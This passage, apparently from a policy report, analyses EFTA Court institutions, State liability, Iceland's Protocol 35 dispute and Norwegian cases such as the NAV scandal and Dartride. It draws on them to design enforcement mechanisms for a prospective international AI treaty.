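The EFTA Court is vulnerable to the same tactic. All three governments must agree on each judge, and the court's decisions are valid only if all three judges take part. Hreinsson's current term ends on 31 December 2026, according to the EFTA Court's *President Páll Hreinsson reappointed for a further six-year period as a Judge* (2020). If the governments failed to agree on a successor, the court could stop working unless the outgoing judge stayed on. EU governments leave themselves more time. They have already reappointed a Danish judge for a term beginning in October 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU courts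 renew key posts as judge terms approach major expiration deadlines*.

The three states have not used this tactic to close their court, probably because they need the court to keep their place in the EU's market. The United States and China would have no comparable reason to keep an AI court open after it ruled against them.

### Four ways to judge an AI dispute

The parties could choose a standing court, arbitrators appointed for each dispute, a panel of technical experts or a council of government representatives.

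| Option | Speed | Secrecy | Expertise | Risk of blocked appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing court | Usually a year or more, but interim orders can be quick | Needs closed hearings | Strong on law, weak on AI | High if all parties must agree |
| Ad hoc arbitration | Slow to start, often years in total | Good, because hearings can be private | Parties can choose specialists | Low if an outsider fills empty seats |
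| Technical panel | Days or weeks if already in place | Good if few people see the evidence | Strong on AI, weak on law | Moderate |
| Political council | Days if members agree, otherwise no limit | Poor, because rivals sit on it | Depends on its advisers | None, but members can block decisions |

A standing court is best at interpreting the same rules consistently over many years. Its main weakness is that it may not see the evidence it needs. A case about a secret data centre might depend on chip records that a government will not show to foreign judges. The court could let a few cleared experts examine the records and report their conclusions, but the judges would then have to trust findings they could not fully check.

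Arbitration is harder to block. When China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea, the president of the Law of the Sea tribunal appointed the remaining arbitrators. The case still took three and a half years, and China rejected the award in 2016. Arbitrators could settle disputes about money or past conduct, but most training runs would be over before they ruled.

Experts can be faster because they answer narrower questions, such as whether a site's chips could have carried out a given run. But a neutral engineer took about 21 months to decide a dispute between India and Pakistan over the Baglihar dam. An AI panel would have to exist before the dispute and have access to the inspectors' data. Like the inspectors, its members might have ties to the companies they judge.

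A political council can act within days if its members want to, and it can weigh consequences that judges would ignore, but it can also disregard the facts. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in August 2002, but the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is made up of governments, did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Some of that delay left room for negotiation, which may be sensible with nuclear programmes that take years but would be much riskier with a training run that takes months.

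The parties could divide the work. A technical panel would establish the facts within days and could order a short halt. A standing court would review the halt, interpret the treaty and decide whether the state was in breach. The council would handle only the political response, so it could not overturn a factual finding simply because it was inconvenient.

The panel and the court would both need protection against blocked appointments. Judges could serve a single nine-year term and stay until a successor arrives. When a judge on the EFTA Court cannot sit, the other two choose a substitute from a list that the governments agreed on in advance, and if they cannot agree, the president draws a name by lot. An AI agreement could fill vacancies the same way, provided the parties agree on a long enough list before anyone knows which cases will come up.

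Such protection might make governments more reluctant to join, because they could no longer stop a court they thought had exceeded its powers. The treaty should therefore limit those powers clearly and give governments a lawful way to correct the court. For example, it could forbid the judges to create new obligations and let three quarters of the parties, including some from each pillar, adopt a different interpretation for future cases. WTO members could similarly adopt interpretations by a three-quarters majority, but they never used this power to answer the American complaints. To make the power usable, the AI agreement could require the council to vote within 60 days whenever a party asks it to correct a ruling.

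## Giving the rules force in national law without primacy

When the EFTA Court rules against a state, the national law stays in force and the state's judges continue to apply it. The EEA has four substitutes for primacy and direct effect: a duty to enact the common rules, a duty to interpret national law in line with them, a priority clause in national law, and a duty to compensate people harmed by a state's breach of the agreement (State liability).

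### The four substitutes

Article 7 of the EEA Agreement obliges each state to put the common rules into its own law. In *Criminal proceedings against A* (2007), the EFTA Court held that the agreement alone produces neither direct effect nor primacy. *Transnational Judicial Cooperation in the Light of Legal Pluralism* (Hannesson 2012) explains that national courts therefore need not apply a rule that their state has failed to enact or has enacted badly.

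Judges must also interpret national law, as far as their own legal methods allow, to achieve the purpose of the EEA rule. If an AI licensing statute did not make clear whether "training" includes further work on an existing model, a judge would choose the reading that fits the treaty. But if the statute exempted a company by name, the judge could not remove the exemption through interpretation.

Protocol 35 deals with conflicts that interpretation cannot resolve. It requires the EFTA states to introduce, "if necessary", a statutory provision under which EEA rules prevail over other statutes. The EFTA Court has limited this priority to rules that the state has already implemented and that are unconditional and sufficiently precise. A ban on unlicensed training runs above a stated threshold would probably qualify, but a duty to "promote safe development" would not.

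A priority clause can make an ordinary statute prevail over a later one, even though parliaments can normally override their earlier laws. Under the clause, judges presume that parliament did not intend a later statute to depart from the agreement unless that statute expressly says so.

State liability comes last. It leaves the national law as it is and pays people for what the breach cost them.

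| Substitute | What a person gets | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to enact | A national rule to rely on | Parliament acts late, badly or not at all |
| Interpretation | The reading of an unclear law that fits the treaty | The national law is clear |
| Priority clause | The EEA rule in place of a conflicting statute | The state never properly enacted the EEA rule |
| State liability | Compensation | Nobody can prove a loss and its cause |

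### How an unpaid employee established State liability

The EEA Agreement does not mention State liability. The EFTA Court established it in 1998 in the case of Erla María Sveinbjörnsdóttir, whose employer had gone bankrupt owing her wages. A directive required states to guarantee such wages, but Icelandic law excluded her because her brother was a major shareholder in the company. She sued the state for incorrectly implementing the directive. The Reykjavík court referred the case to the EFTA Court on 12 November 1997, according to *Erla María Sveinbjörnsdóttir v Iceland*.

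The EU's Court of Justice had accepted State liability in 1991, in a case about the same directive. According to Hannesson, the EFTA Court relied on the purpose of the EEA Agreement rather than trying to apply that ruling through Article 6, which covers EU rulings from before the agreement was signed.

The judges first reasoned that the agreement was more than an ordinary treaty and that it created "a distinct legal order of its own", even if it integrated its members less deeply than the EU did. Its aims included homogeneity, and equal treatment and equal opportunities for individuals and companies. People in Iceland would not have equal opportunities if their state could deny them a right that people elsewhere had without owing them compensation. The judges also relied on the duty of loyalty in Article 3. They concluded that a state must pay for the loss it causes by implementing a directive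 incorrectly.

Baudenbacher (2026) recalls in *Protocol 35* that Iceland, Norway, Sweden and the European Commission all argued against state liability, while the EFTA Surveillance Authority argued for it. The opponents had a serious case, because the EFTA states had deliberately refused to transfer legislative power, and liability would make them pay damages for using the freedom they had kept. Baudenbacher, who was a judge on the court at the time, answers that the lack of direct effect made liability more necessary. Without either, people could neither enforce the EEA rule nor recover their losses.

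National courts settled the matter by basing state liability on their own law. In December 1999 Iceland's Supreme Court held that the state owed Sveinbjörnsdóttir compensation under the Icelandic statute that enacted the EEA Agreement. Norway's Supreme Court used the same argument in 2005. The Government of Iceland (2025) described state liability as settled case law in written observations to the EFTA Court.

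### What a claimant has to prove

*Karlsson*, a 2002 case, extended the principle of state liability beyond directives. Iceland had kept its state monopoly on importing alcohol after the EEA Agreement took effect, and an importer claimed compensation for lost business. The EFTA Court held that states are also liable for breaching the main agreement, as Iceland had, and that a claimant can win compensation even if the rule breached could not be enforced directly in a national court. It added that liability in the EEA need not match the EU version in every respect. In *Dartride*, a later Norwegian case, the EFTA Court (2025) considered liability for the actions of national courts.

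A claimant must meet three conditions:

1. The rule that the state broke must be intended to give rights to individuals.
2. The breach must be sufficiently serious. Judges consider how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left the state and whether the state broke it deliberately.
3. The breach must have directly caused the claimant's loss.

National courts apply these conditions under their own procedures, which must not make compensation impossible or excessively difficult to obtain.

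### Iceland's missing priority clause

Iceland tried to fulfil Protocol 35 with Article 3 of its 1993 EEA Act, which requires judges to interpret statutes, "in so far as appropriate", in conformity with the EEA Agreement. Under the notes accompanying the bill, judges would also treat EEA rules as special rules that still apply despite a later conflicting statute, unless parliament expressly decided otherwise. Parliament did not put such a priority clause in the Act.

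Iceland's Supreme Court seems to have let an EEA rule prevail over a national law only once. In 2003 Hörður Einarsson won a case against the higher value-added tax on books in foreign languages. The court treated the EEA ban on discriminatory taxes as a special rule. But the tax law was also older than the EEA Act, so the usual rule that the newer law prevails would have led to the same result.

Later rulings were less favourable to EEA law. In 2006 the courts refused to set aside a ban on displaying tobacco in shops, and said that even if the ban broke EEA law, a shopkeeper could at most receive damages. In a 2010 product liability case, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot use interpretation to disregard the wording of an Icelandic statute, and it has followed that ruling since.

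The EFTA Surveillance Authority raised the matter in a letter of 11 April 2012, and Iceland did not reply. Its *Letter of formal notice to Iceland concerning Iceland’s implementation of Protocol 35* (2017), dated 13 December, opened the infringement procedure. The Authority argued that Protocol 35 covers conflicts that remain after judges have interpreted the law as far as they can, so a rule of interpretation cannot fulfil it. As a result, people in Iceland could not rely even on the free movement of goods, persons, services and capital against a later statute, although Iceland had enacted all four freedoms.

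One of the Authority's examples was a case in which Iceland prosecuted someone for importing 1,050 nicotine filters for e-cigarettes, which shops in Britain sold legally. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to ask the EFTA Court whether the Icelandic ban was lawful, because criminal liability depended on Icelandic law. It had rejected similar requests in 2006, 2013 and 2014. The missing clause also kept questions from reaching the EFTA Court, because the judges saw no use in an opinion that could not change the outcome.

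### Three failed bills and a lawsuit

The Authority sent its reasoned opinion in 2020. In 2022 the Icelandic government said it was willing to change the law, so the Authority waited.

Þórdís Kolbrún Reykfjörð Gylfadóttir, then foreign minister and deputy leader of the Independence Party, introduced the first bill in 2023. The party could not pass it because its coalition partner, the Left-Greens, opposed it, according to the Icelandic news site DV. Two governments have introduced bills a total of three times. In 2025 members of the Centre Party, which also opposes EU membership, filibustered the bill, as Kjartansson reports.

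The Authority had reportedly put its court case on hold until after the August 2026 referendum on EU membership talks (Kjartansson and Bernharðsdóttir, 2026, *Skoða að stefna Íslandi vegna bókunar 35*). After voters rejected the talks, the government promised to give the bill priority. The Centre Party's leader thought it would be astonishing to push the bill through after such a result (Sæberg, 2026, *Ekkert ákveðið á fundinum*). Nobody asked voters about Protocol 35, so the result doesn't settle the matter for either side.

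The foreign minister, Þorgerður Katrín Gunnarsdóttir, introduced a fourth bill in late September. A week later, on 30 September, the Authority announced that it was taking Iceland to the EFTA Court. Árni Páll Árnason, a member of its College, told Vísir that the Authority could not wait forever and had warned Iceland it would sue if parliament did not act in its last session. Gunnarsdóttir expected the Authority to drop the case if the bill passed, but Árnason promised only to consider any changes Iceland made.

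At the start of November the bill was with parliament's foreign affairs committee and a second debate was approaching, according to DV's *Hvað gera Sjálfstæðismenn nú?* (2026). By 23 November parliament had still not passed it, and DV reported that one Independence Party member after another was speaking against a bill their own party had first proposed.

The Authority is also responsible for some of the delay. It took five years and eight months to go from its unanswered letter to a formal notice, and about three more years to issue a reasoned opinion. It could have sued at any time after the deadline in that opinion.

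### One parent's claim

Anna Bryndís Einarsdóttir worked as a doctor in Denmark before she moved home to Iceland in autumn 2019. She had a child a few months later. Iceland's parental leave fund ignored her Danish income and paid her only the minimum benefit.

In July 2022 the EFTA Court advised that the fund should have based her benefit on the income of someone in Iceland with comparable qualifications and work. Iceland's Supreme Court agreed in 2024 that the parental leave law was incompatible with EEA rules. But the law was so clear that the judges could not interpret it in her favour, so she lost. (Kjartansson dates the court's finding that Iceland lacks a priority rule to 2023, but Berliner Zeitung gives 2024.)

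Einarsdóttir then brought a separate case for damages. In September 2026 the Supreme Court awarded her about 2.7 million krónur, just under €20,000, plus interest and costs. By then her child was more than six years old. Parliament had changed the parental leave law in July 2025.

Iceland had already met its duty to enact the EEA rule in its own law. Interpretation could not reconcile the benefits law with that rule because the law's wording was clear. Einarsdóttir would probably have won the benefit in her first case if there had been a priority clause, but there was none, so she had to rely on State liability. Olgeirsson (2026) reported in *Hafnar sælgætis- og fæðingarorlofsmálum sem rökum fyrir bókun 35* that Sigríður Andersen, who leads the Centre Party's members in parliament, called the use of Einarsdóttir's case in the debate misleading.

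Einarsdóttir eventually received full compensation, but state liability is a weak deterrent if few people sue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law wrongly denies 100 parents 2.7 million krónur each, which saves the state 270 million. Ten of them sue and win, and interest and legal costs raise each payment by half. The state pays 40.5 million and keeps 229.5 million. It would lose money only if more than two thirds of the parents sued and won. A government that wanted to break an agreement could make this calculation, though nothing suggests that Iceland did.

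### The sovereignty objection

The main objection to the bill is that it would give away power that Iceland's constitution does not let parliament give away. A Supreme Court attorney who made this case in Vísir says Iceland chose a rule of interpretation in 1993 because its constitution, unlike Norway's, has no provision for transferring legislative power to international bodies. The EEA agreement has since grown from about 1,850 acts to more than 9,200. A priority clause would cover all of them, and every future act, merely because they came from the EEA. New energy rules, for example, might suit Iceland's isolated electricity grid badly and still prevail over Icelandic law.

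The attorney adds that the Authority made no formal objection for 25 years. The actual period was just under 24 years, and the Authority had asked its question, which went unanswered, after 18 years.

Supporters reply that the clause would rank one Icelandic law above another, because it would give priority only to EEA rules that Iceland has enacted. The constitution would remain above both, and parliament could still depart from an EEA rule if it did so expressly. The law professor Hafsteinn Dan Kristjánsson has little doubt that the bill is constitutional, although he expects a court challenge soon after it passes (Ragnarsson 2026, *Stjórnarskráin trompi alltaf bókun 35*).

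Bjarni Benediktsson, an earlier foreign minister, told parliament in 2024 that it must always have the last word. He said it could pass laws that broke EEA rules and accept the consequences, though he conceded that this would not fully respect Protocol 35. So the bill would make parliament say openly when it had decided not to comply, but it would not guarantee that Iceland complies.

The attorney's strongest point is that parliament cannot check every bill against 9,200 acts, so it may not know when it needs to use its right to depart from one. But parliament can also take away people's rights by accident for the same reason, as Hildur Sverrisdóttir of the Independence Party argued in 2025, before she turned against the bill. The main disagreement is about which law should prevail when parliament has not noticed a conflict. The EEA rule seems the better default, because parliament can reverse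 an unwelcome result by amending one statute, whereas each person harmed when the other law prevails may need two lawsuits, as Einarsdóttir did.

*Við erum ekki að gera þetta til að gleðja fólk í Brussel* (Arnardóttir, 2026) reports that Andersen would rather let the EFTA Court decide first and reopen the question only if Iceland loses. Pálsson (2026), in *Samkeppnisstöðu atvinnulífisins fórnað fyrir Miðflokkinn*, finds it ironic that parties which opposed EU membership because it meant accepting international courts now trust the EFTA Court over their own parliament. Still, one advantage of waiting is that it would test whether Protocol 35 requires a general priority clause.

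### Whether Iceland already complies

Baudenbacher thinks Iceland may not need a general priority clause. He reads the words "if necessary" as a test of results, so the clause is unnecessary if interpretation, State liability and other remedies already make EEA rights effective in Iceland. On this reading, the Authority would have to identify genuine conflicts between an implemented EEA rule and another statute, and show that nothing else in Icelandic law resolves them. One wrong result might justify correcting the law that produced it, but not adopting a general clause.

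He supports this by comparing Iceland with Norway. Under section 2 of Norway's EEA Act, provisions that fulfil EEA obligations take priority over other provisions on the same matter. Even a ministerial regulation can prevail over a later statute if it implements an EEA rule. But section 2 doesn't help people who need an EEA rule that Norway never properly enacted.

Veronika Finanger was injured while riding in a car with a drunk driver. Norwegian law denied her insurance compensation because she had chosen to ride with him. The EEA's motor insurance directives did not allow this exclusion, but Norway had not implemented them properly, and in 2000 its Supreme Court applied the national rule despite section 2. She did not establish the state's liability until 2005. Baudenbacher compares her to Einarsdóttir in Iceland, since both women lost their first cases and could then turn to state liability.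 He adds that section 2 did not stop Norway from wrongly prosecuting people over benefits for years.

The comparison shows that a priority clause is not enough, but Iceland may still need one. Baudenbacher himself points out that Norway had not properly enacted the rule Finanger needed, whereas Iceland may well have enacted the one Einarsdóttir needed. If so, a clause like section 2 could have helped her.

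He also praises Iceland's courts for referring questions to the EFTA Court and taking the answers seriously. They did so in Einarsdóttir's case, but the refusals that the Authority lists suggest that this is not their general practice. Protocol 35 also weakens his argument, because it promises that EEA rules will "prevail", whereas damages leave the conflicting law in force. Iceland's Supreme Court has found that Icelandic law contains no such rule. The Authority therefore seems more likely to win, although the words "if necessary" give Iceland a respectable defence.

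### What an AI agreement could require

Iceland already faces a version of this question about AI. DV's *Lilja Rannveig baunar á þingmann Miðflokksins* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Snorri Másson, a Centre Party member of parliament, asked what the government meant by joining an international call to keep the most powerful models under human control, and how it was following up. The call contains no rules for judges to apply. A binding AI agreement would have to specify what each state must put into its own law.

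Protocol 35 to the EEA Agreement left each state to judge whether it needed a new provision, and Iceland and the EFTA Surveillance Authority still disagree about whether Iceland needed one. An AI agreement could instead require states to enact an exact priority clause set out in an annex. Anyone could check on the first day whether a state had enacted it, whereas finding out whether a looser system works can take years of court cases. States with unusual constitutions could propose another wording, but the other parties should have to approve it in advance.

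The agreement should also require each state to have the clause in effect before it receives any benefits. Iceland has had access to the EU's market since 1994 and has kept it throughout the dispute, so it has had little reason to hurry. If an AI agreement offered access to advanced chips, that access could begin on the day the clause took effect. This would delay some states' entry, but they would have to settle their constitutional arguments while they still had something to gain.

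**A short list of protected rules.** The Icelandic attorney's worry about 9,200 acts would carry much less weight if the clause covered only ten or so central rules, such as the duty to license large training runs and inspectors' right of entry. Members of parliament could realistically know them all. Technical details could change without gaining priority over statutes, except for numbers that the central rules depend on, such as the licensing threshold.

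A parliament that insists on having final authority could keep the power to depart from a protected rule, provided that it names the rule in the statute. Canada's constitution lets legislatures override certain rights in this way for up to five years at a time. In an AI agreement, the override should take effect only some months after the state has notified the other parties, so that they have time to respond before a forbidden training run starts.

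An override would still break the agreement, but the other parties would learn of the breach from a published law rather than from a spy or a whistleblower.

Priority clauses would also bind some countries more tightly than others. In US courts, a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty, so a priority clause there could work only as a presumption about what Congress intended. In China, judges would be unlikely to set aside a measure that the leadership wanted. A government with independent courts would be accepting a real constraint in return for one that might not be enforced, and could reasonably ask for more inspections of the other side to compensate.

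The four substitutes can deal with a published law that favours a national company. No clause helps against a secret exemption, such as an unrecorded instruction to a regulator to ignore violations, because nobody will challenge it.

### Who would sue over a shared risk

Einarsdóttir could show exactly what the breach had cost her. Many breaches of an AI agreement would have no such victim. Suppose an unlicensed training run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths, more than most industrial accidents cause. Yet in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 there is no accident, so nobody has a loss to prove. If the accident does happen, the state may be unable to pay for the damage.

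A claimant would probably fail the first condition for State liability as well, because a licensing rule protects the public in general. The treaty could fix this by stating that the rule gives rights to individuals, but the claimant would still have suffered no loss. A priority clause is therefore more useful than liability for shared risks, because it lets a judge set aside an unlawful exemption before the training run starts, as long as someone is entitled to bring the case.

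The surveillance body is the obvious candidate to bring cases. The EFTA Surveillance Authority opened its Protocol 35 case without a complaint, after reading Supreme Court judgments. But the case then took 14 years to reach the EFTA Court, and a surveillance body may also be reluctant to confront a powerful member. Other people therefore need a way to act when it does not.

Associations could be one check on the EFTA Surveillance Authority. The Norwegian Bankers' Association complained to the Authority in 1995 about subsidies to a state housing bank, and the Authority closed the case two years later. In June 1998 the EFTA Court allowed the association to challenge that decision (EFTA Court, 2024). The court gave weight to the fact that the association represented its members, had made the original complaint and had taken part in the procedure.

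The ruling concerned state aid, and the bankers had a commercial interest. Groups that defend a public interest may find it harder to bring a case. One such group, the Icelandic Nature Conservation Association, sued the Authority with others on 4 July 2026 (EFTA Court, *The Icelandic Nature Conservation Association and others v EFTA Surveillance Authority*, 2026). An AI agreement should define the right to sue in its text rather than leave it to case law. It could list the kinds of organisations that may challenge a decision to drop a case, and let them ask national courts to suspend an exemption.

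Rival developers could also sue. A company that has paid for safety tests and waited for its licence can measure the business it loses to one that skipped both, and it knows the industry well enough to notice violations. But it also has a motive to exaggerate, and companies that all benefit from weak enforcement might agree not to sue one another. Other states could sue too, although governments often avoid legal disputes with countries whose help they need elsewhere.

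The agreement could also replace compensation with a fixed payment for each breach, which the state would owe to a common fund even if nobody could prove a loss. To encourage private cases, the fund could give part of the payment to whoever brought the successful claim. Similarly, in the United States, a private person who sues over fraud on the government's behalf can keep a share of what it recovers. Such rewards would attract some weak claims, but also engineers who know about a breach and would otherwise have more to lose than to gain by revealing it.

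## Securing the cooperation of national courts and administrations

A priority clause has no effect until somebody applies it. In the EEA EFTA states that person is usually a caseworker, a government lawyer or a judge, and neither the EFTA Surveillance Authority nor the EFTA Court can give them orders. The EEA Agreement relies on their duty of loyalty under Article 3. Norway's Supreme Court has openly disagreed with the EFTA Court about what that duty requires of judges, but this did far less harm than the years in which Norwegian officials and judges broke EEA law without noticing.

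### What the duty of loyalty requires

Article 3 of the EEA Agreement binds states, which rely on officials and judges to fulfil their obligations. Ministries must get the common rules enacted properly, and agencies must apply them even if their own manuals conflict with them. The EFTA Court has repeatedly held that judges share this duty, and they must make people's EEA rights fully effective in the cases they decide.

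In *Loyalty vs. Sovereignty* (Verfassungsblog, 2020), Baudenbacher argues that government lawyers should present EEA law to national judges as objectively as possible, without omitting important precedents or routinely opposing requests to the EFTA Court. He accuses the Government Attorney, which represents the Norwegian state in court, of routinely opposing such requests from the start.

In the EU, a binding procedure backs the duty of loyalty. A country's highest court must ask the Court of Justice when the meaning of an EU rule is unclear, and must follow the answer. A highest court in the EEA EFTA states may decide the question alone, so a foreign company's rights in Oslo can depend on whether Norwegian judges choose to ask another court. For this reason Baudenbacher, writing on Rett24, considers loyalty even more important in the EEA than in the EU.

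The Authority can enforce the duty in one way, by taking a state to the EFTA Court over a decision by that state's judges. The Court's judgment binds the state.

### The shipyard case

In October 2008 Norway's Tariff Board, which can extend a collective wage agreement to a whole industry, extended parts of one to shipyards. Foreign firms that posted skilled workers to Norwegian yards had to pay them at least 126.67 kroner an hour. For jobs that required nights away from home, they also had to pay an allowance of 25.32 kroner an hour and cover travel, food and lodging.

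STX and other shipyards sued, arguing that these costs restricted the freedom to provide services across borders and went beyond what the EU's directive on posted workers allows. The directive lists the matters on which a host country may impose its own terms, including "minimum rates of pay".

The state won in the Oslo District Court. The appeal court then asked the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion, which arrived on 23 January 2012. The EFTA Court accepted Norway's limit on normal working hours but had doubts about two other rules:

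- Norway could require the allowance only if it served a public interest, such as protecting workers, and was proportionate. The national court had to decide whether it did.
- Travel, food and lodging were expenses and not pay. Norway could make foreign firms cover them only on grounds of public policy, an exception that courts interpret strictly.

The appeal court upheld all the rules anyway, and the Supreme Court of Norway (2013) did the same on 5 March 2013. It held that it had the authority and the duty to decide for itself whether to follow an advisory opinion, but that it would give the opinion significant weight and depart from it only for special reasons.

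The Supreme Court of Norway doubted this one. The directive already allows a host country to set minimum pay, so the judges could not reconcile the extra test for the allowance with EU case law. The European Commission, the EFTA Surveillance Authority and three governments had made much the same argument to the EFTA Court. But the allowance passed the test, so the Supreme Court did not decide the point.

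The court noted that travel, food and lodging cost an average of about 50 kroner for each hour worked. A skilled worker who had to pay these expenses would keep 76.67 kroner of the minimum wage. The court again avoided a final answer and relied on the public policy exception. It reasoned that if foreign firms could escape these costs, they would undercut Norwegian wages, which over time could weaken the unions and the country's system of coordinated wage bargaining. The shipyards replied that the system had survived much worse. Ragnar Nymoen, the economist whose analysis the judges relied on most, thought nobody could know at what point it would break down.

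The Supreme Court relied on an exception that the EFTA Court had left open, so it did not formally reject the opinion. But it interpreted the exception generously. EU case law reserves the public policy exception for a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and a gradual decline in union membership is not an obvious example.

Nordic Labour Journal's *The Efta court clashes with Norway’s Supreme Court* describes the judgment as the first in which the Supreme Court went against the EFTA Court's clear directions. Baudenbacher, then the EFTA Court's president, attacked the judgment in a Norwegian law journal. The shipyards could not appeal, but he pointed out that the Authority could still sue Norway.

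After a complaint in autumn 2013, the EFTA Surveillance Authority sent Norway a formal notice in October 2016, which covered the expenses rule but not the allowance. Norway replied that employers and unions had to find the solution. They renegotiated their agreements in April 2018 but left the expenses rule unchanged. That October, the Tariff Board limited the rule to travel within Norway, and the Authority's staff proposed closing the case, according to the Authority's *Complaint against Norway concerning posting of workers* (2018). The change took effect five years and nine months after the Supreme Court's judgment. By then the EU had amended its directive along the same lines, which probably made it easier for Norway to give way.

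The EFTA Court's view of the expenses prevailed in the end, while the Norwegian court's view of the allowance stood because the Authority found too little reason to pursue Norway over it.

### Irish Bank and the decision to ask

While the shipyard case was on its way to Norway's Supreme Court, the EFTA Court used an Icelandic case to explain when judges should ask for its opinion. Irish Bank Resolution Corporation held two bonds issued by Kaupthing, an Icelandic bank that collapsed in 2008. The corporation missed the deadline for claiming its money and argued that Kaupthing should have notified it individually. The Reykjavík District Court decided to ask the EFTA Court about this. Kaupthing appealed, and Iceland's Supreme Court allowed the request but substantially rewrote the questions.

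The EFTA Court answered the rewritten questions together with the district court's original first question, and agreed with the creditor. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case E-18/11 Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Ltd and Kaupthing Bank* (2012), the court accepted that national courts decide for themselves whether they need an opinion. It called its relationship with the highest national courts "more partner-like" than the equivalent relationship in the EU, but added two considerations those courts should weigh.

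One argument was loyalty combined with reciprocity, meaning equally enforceable rights on both sides. An Icelandic company with a case before Germany's highest court benefits from that court's duty to refer questions to the Court of Justice. A German company in Iceland would be worse off if the Icelandic Supreme Court never referred questions to another court.

The other was the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. A country's highest court may be acting arbitrarily if it refuses, without giving reasons, to request an opinion, and the same may be true if it blocks or rewrites a lower court's questions. Adding this right was shrewd because the convention has its own court in Strasbourg, whose judgments do bind Iceland and Norway. An obligation that is weak under the EEA Agreement can become stronger if it overlaps with one in another treaty.

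### What "advisory" means

Norway bases its case on the treaty's text, which makes the opinions advisory and the requests voluntary. The Norwegian Government's *Written observations by the Kingdom of Norway* (2024) notes that the EU's judges, in Opinion 1/91, called a voluntary procedure with non-binding answers fundamentally different from the EU's. The government also cites two later Supreme Court rulings, from 2016 and 2021, under which Norwegian courts must normally follow an opinion unless they have "weighty and compelling reasons" not to, which seems stricter than the 2013 test of "special reasons".

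Baudenbacher replies that such tests mean little when the Supreme Court itself decides whether it has met them. He also notes that it referred no questions to the EFTA Court between 2002 and 2015, though it dealt with some 50 cases involving EEA law, and that it declined to follow the EFTA Court on alcohol advertising, gambling and posted workers. In his view, the duty of loyalty can oblige a court to request an opinion in an individual case, and a court that departs from an opinion must give very good reasons.

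Some of those 50 cases may have been clear, and in others, such as the shipyard case, a lower court had already asked the EFTA Court for an opinion. Still, 13 years of cases probably raised some question worth asking. Baudenbacher's argument is weaker where he treats the freedom to depart from an opinion as a mere formality, because an opinion that courts must always follow is a binding ruling. The shipyards had suggested a middle course, in which a court that doubts an opinion asks the EFTA Court a further question. Baudenbacher also objects to second requests, such as the one in Fosen-Linjen, but little remains of the partnership if judges may neither depart from an opinion nor query it.

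### The NAV scandal

The shipyards had good lawyers and the support of the employers' confederation, whereas the people affected by Norway's largest EEA scandal were mostly ill and living on benefits.

NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, pays sickness benefit, an allowance for people undergoing treatment or retraining because they are too ill to work, and a benefit for parents of seriously ill children. The National Insurance Act generally limited these benefits to people who were in Norway. An EU regulation on social security, which has applied in Norway since June 2012, gives insured people a right to cash sickness benefits while "residing or staying" in another member state. NAV assumed this did not cover temporary trips. It stopped payments to people who had travelled, demanded money back and reported some of them to the police for fraud.

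On 28 October 2019 the government announced that courts had wrongly convicted at least 48 people, 36 of whom had received prison sentences, and that NAV had wrongly demanded repayment from about 2,400. Later reviews found more cases and eventually went back to 1994, when the EEA Agreement took effect.

The National Insurance Court, a tribunal that hears benefit appeals, exposed the error. It began ruling against NAV in 2017, but NAV applied each ruling only to the case at hand and kept applying its own rule to everyone else. In late 2018 the tribunal warned that it was considering asking the EFTA Court for an opinion. NAV changed its practice early the next year, although most of the people affected heard nothing until October. The prospect of an outside opinion seems to have influenced NAV more than its repeated losses before the tribunal.

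Norway's Supreme Court had also missed the problem in 2017, when it sentenced a benefit recipient to prison over undeclared trips to Italy without considering EEA law. After the case was reopened, the Supreme Court consulted the EFTA Court, which replied in May 2021 that the Norwegian rule had been unlawful even before the 2012 regulation because it restricted the freedom to travel abroad to receive services. The Supreme Court acquitted the recipient that July.

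NAV repaid money, an independent commission reopened criminal cases, and the state paid compensation, but these remedies could not give back the time people had spent in prison. A commission of inquiry led by the law professor Finn Arnesen reported in 2020 that the failure involved the ministry, NAV, prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and legal scholars.

### Why the priority clause did not help

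The EU regulation was part of Norwegian law, so Norway's priority clause covered it. In principle, any judge could have acquitted any of the defendants.

But a priority clause resolves a conflict only after someone notices it. Caseworkers followed NAV's guidelines. Prosecutors trusted NAV to know its own field, and defence lawyers argued about whether their clients had travelled or had meant to deceive, so judges rarely had reason to ask whether the travel rule itself was valid.

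These people must have relied heavily on one another. Suppose a caseworker, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge handled each of the 48 cases, and each had an independent 5% chance (an invented figure) of spotting the error. The chance that all 192 would miss it is 0.95^192, or about 1 in 19,000. They did all miss it, so their chances were not independent, and four professionals who start from the same mistaken guideline provide little more protection than one.

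### Dartride and the mistakes of the highest courts

When a country's highest court gets EEA law wrong, the losing party cannot appeal any further. Dartride, a taxi company, wanted compensation because Oslo had not given it permits in 2017. The Authority had already told Norway that its criteria for permits broke EEA law.

Dartride sued the city. In 2020 the Borgarting Court of Appeal ruled that it should have sued the state, and the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal. When Dartride sued the state, the courts held that it was too late. In 2023 it sued the state again, this time for the appeal court's alleged error about whom to sue. The Oslo District Court dismissed the claim, holding that EEA law gives no right to damages for judicial decisions. The next appeal went to a different court, Eidsivating, so that Borgarting would not have to review its own ruling. Svoboda (2025), in *State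 liability for judicial errors in EEA law*, counts this as the eighth round of proceedings.

Eidsivating asked the EFTA Court, which answered on 5 June 2025 that a state can be liable for the decisions of its courts of last instance. The EFTA Court reasoned that state liability applies whichever part of the state commits the breach, and that it matters particularly for these courts because nobody can correct their final decisions. The EU's Court of Justice had reached the same conclusion in *Köbler* in 2003.

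The EFTA Court rejected the argument by the governments of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway that *Köbler* depended on the EU's duty to refer questions, which the EEA lacks. In *Köbler*, a failure to refer helps to show how serious the error was, but liability does not depend on it. The judges agreed with the Authority that the lack of such a duty made liability more necessary. They did not accept that liability would undermine final judgments and judicial independence, because the original judgment stands and the state, not the judge, pays. National courts also decide these claims themselves, so the EFTA Court does not become their superior.

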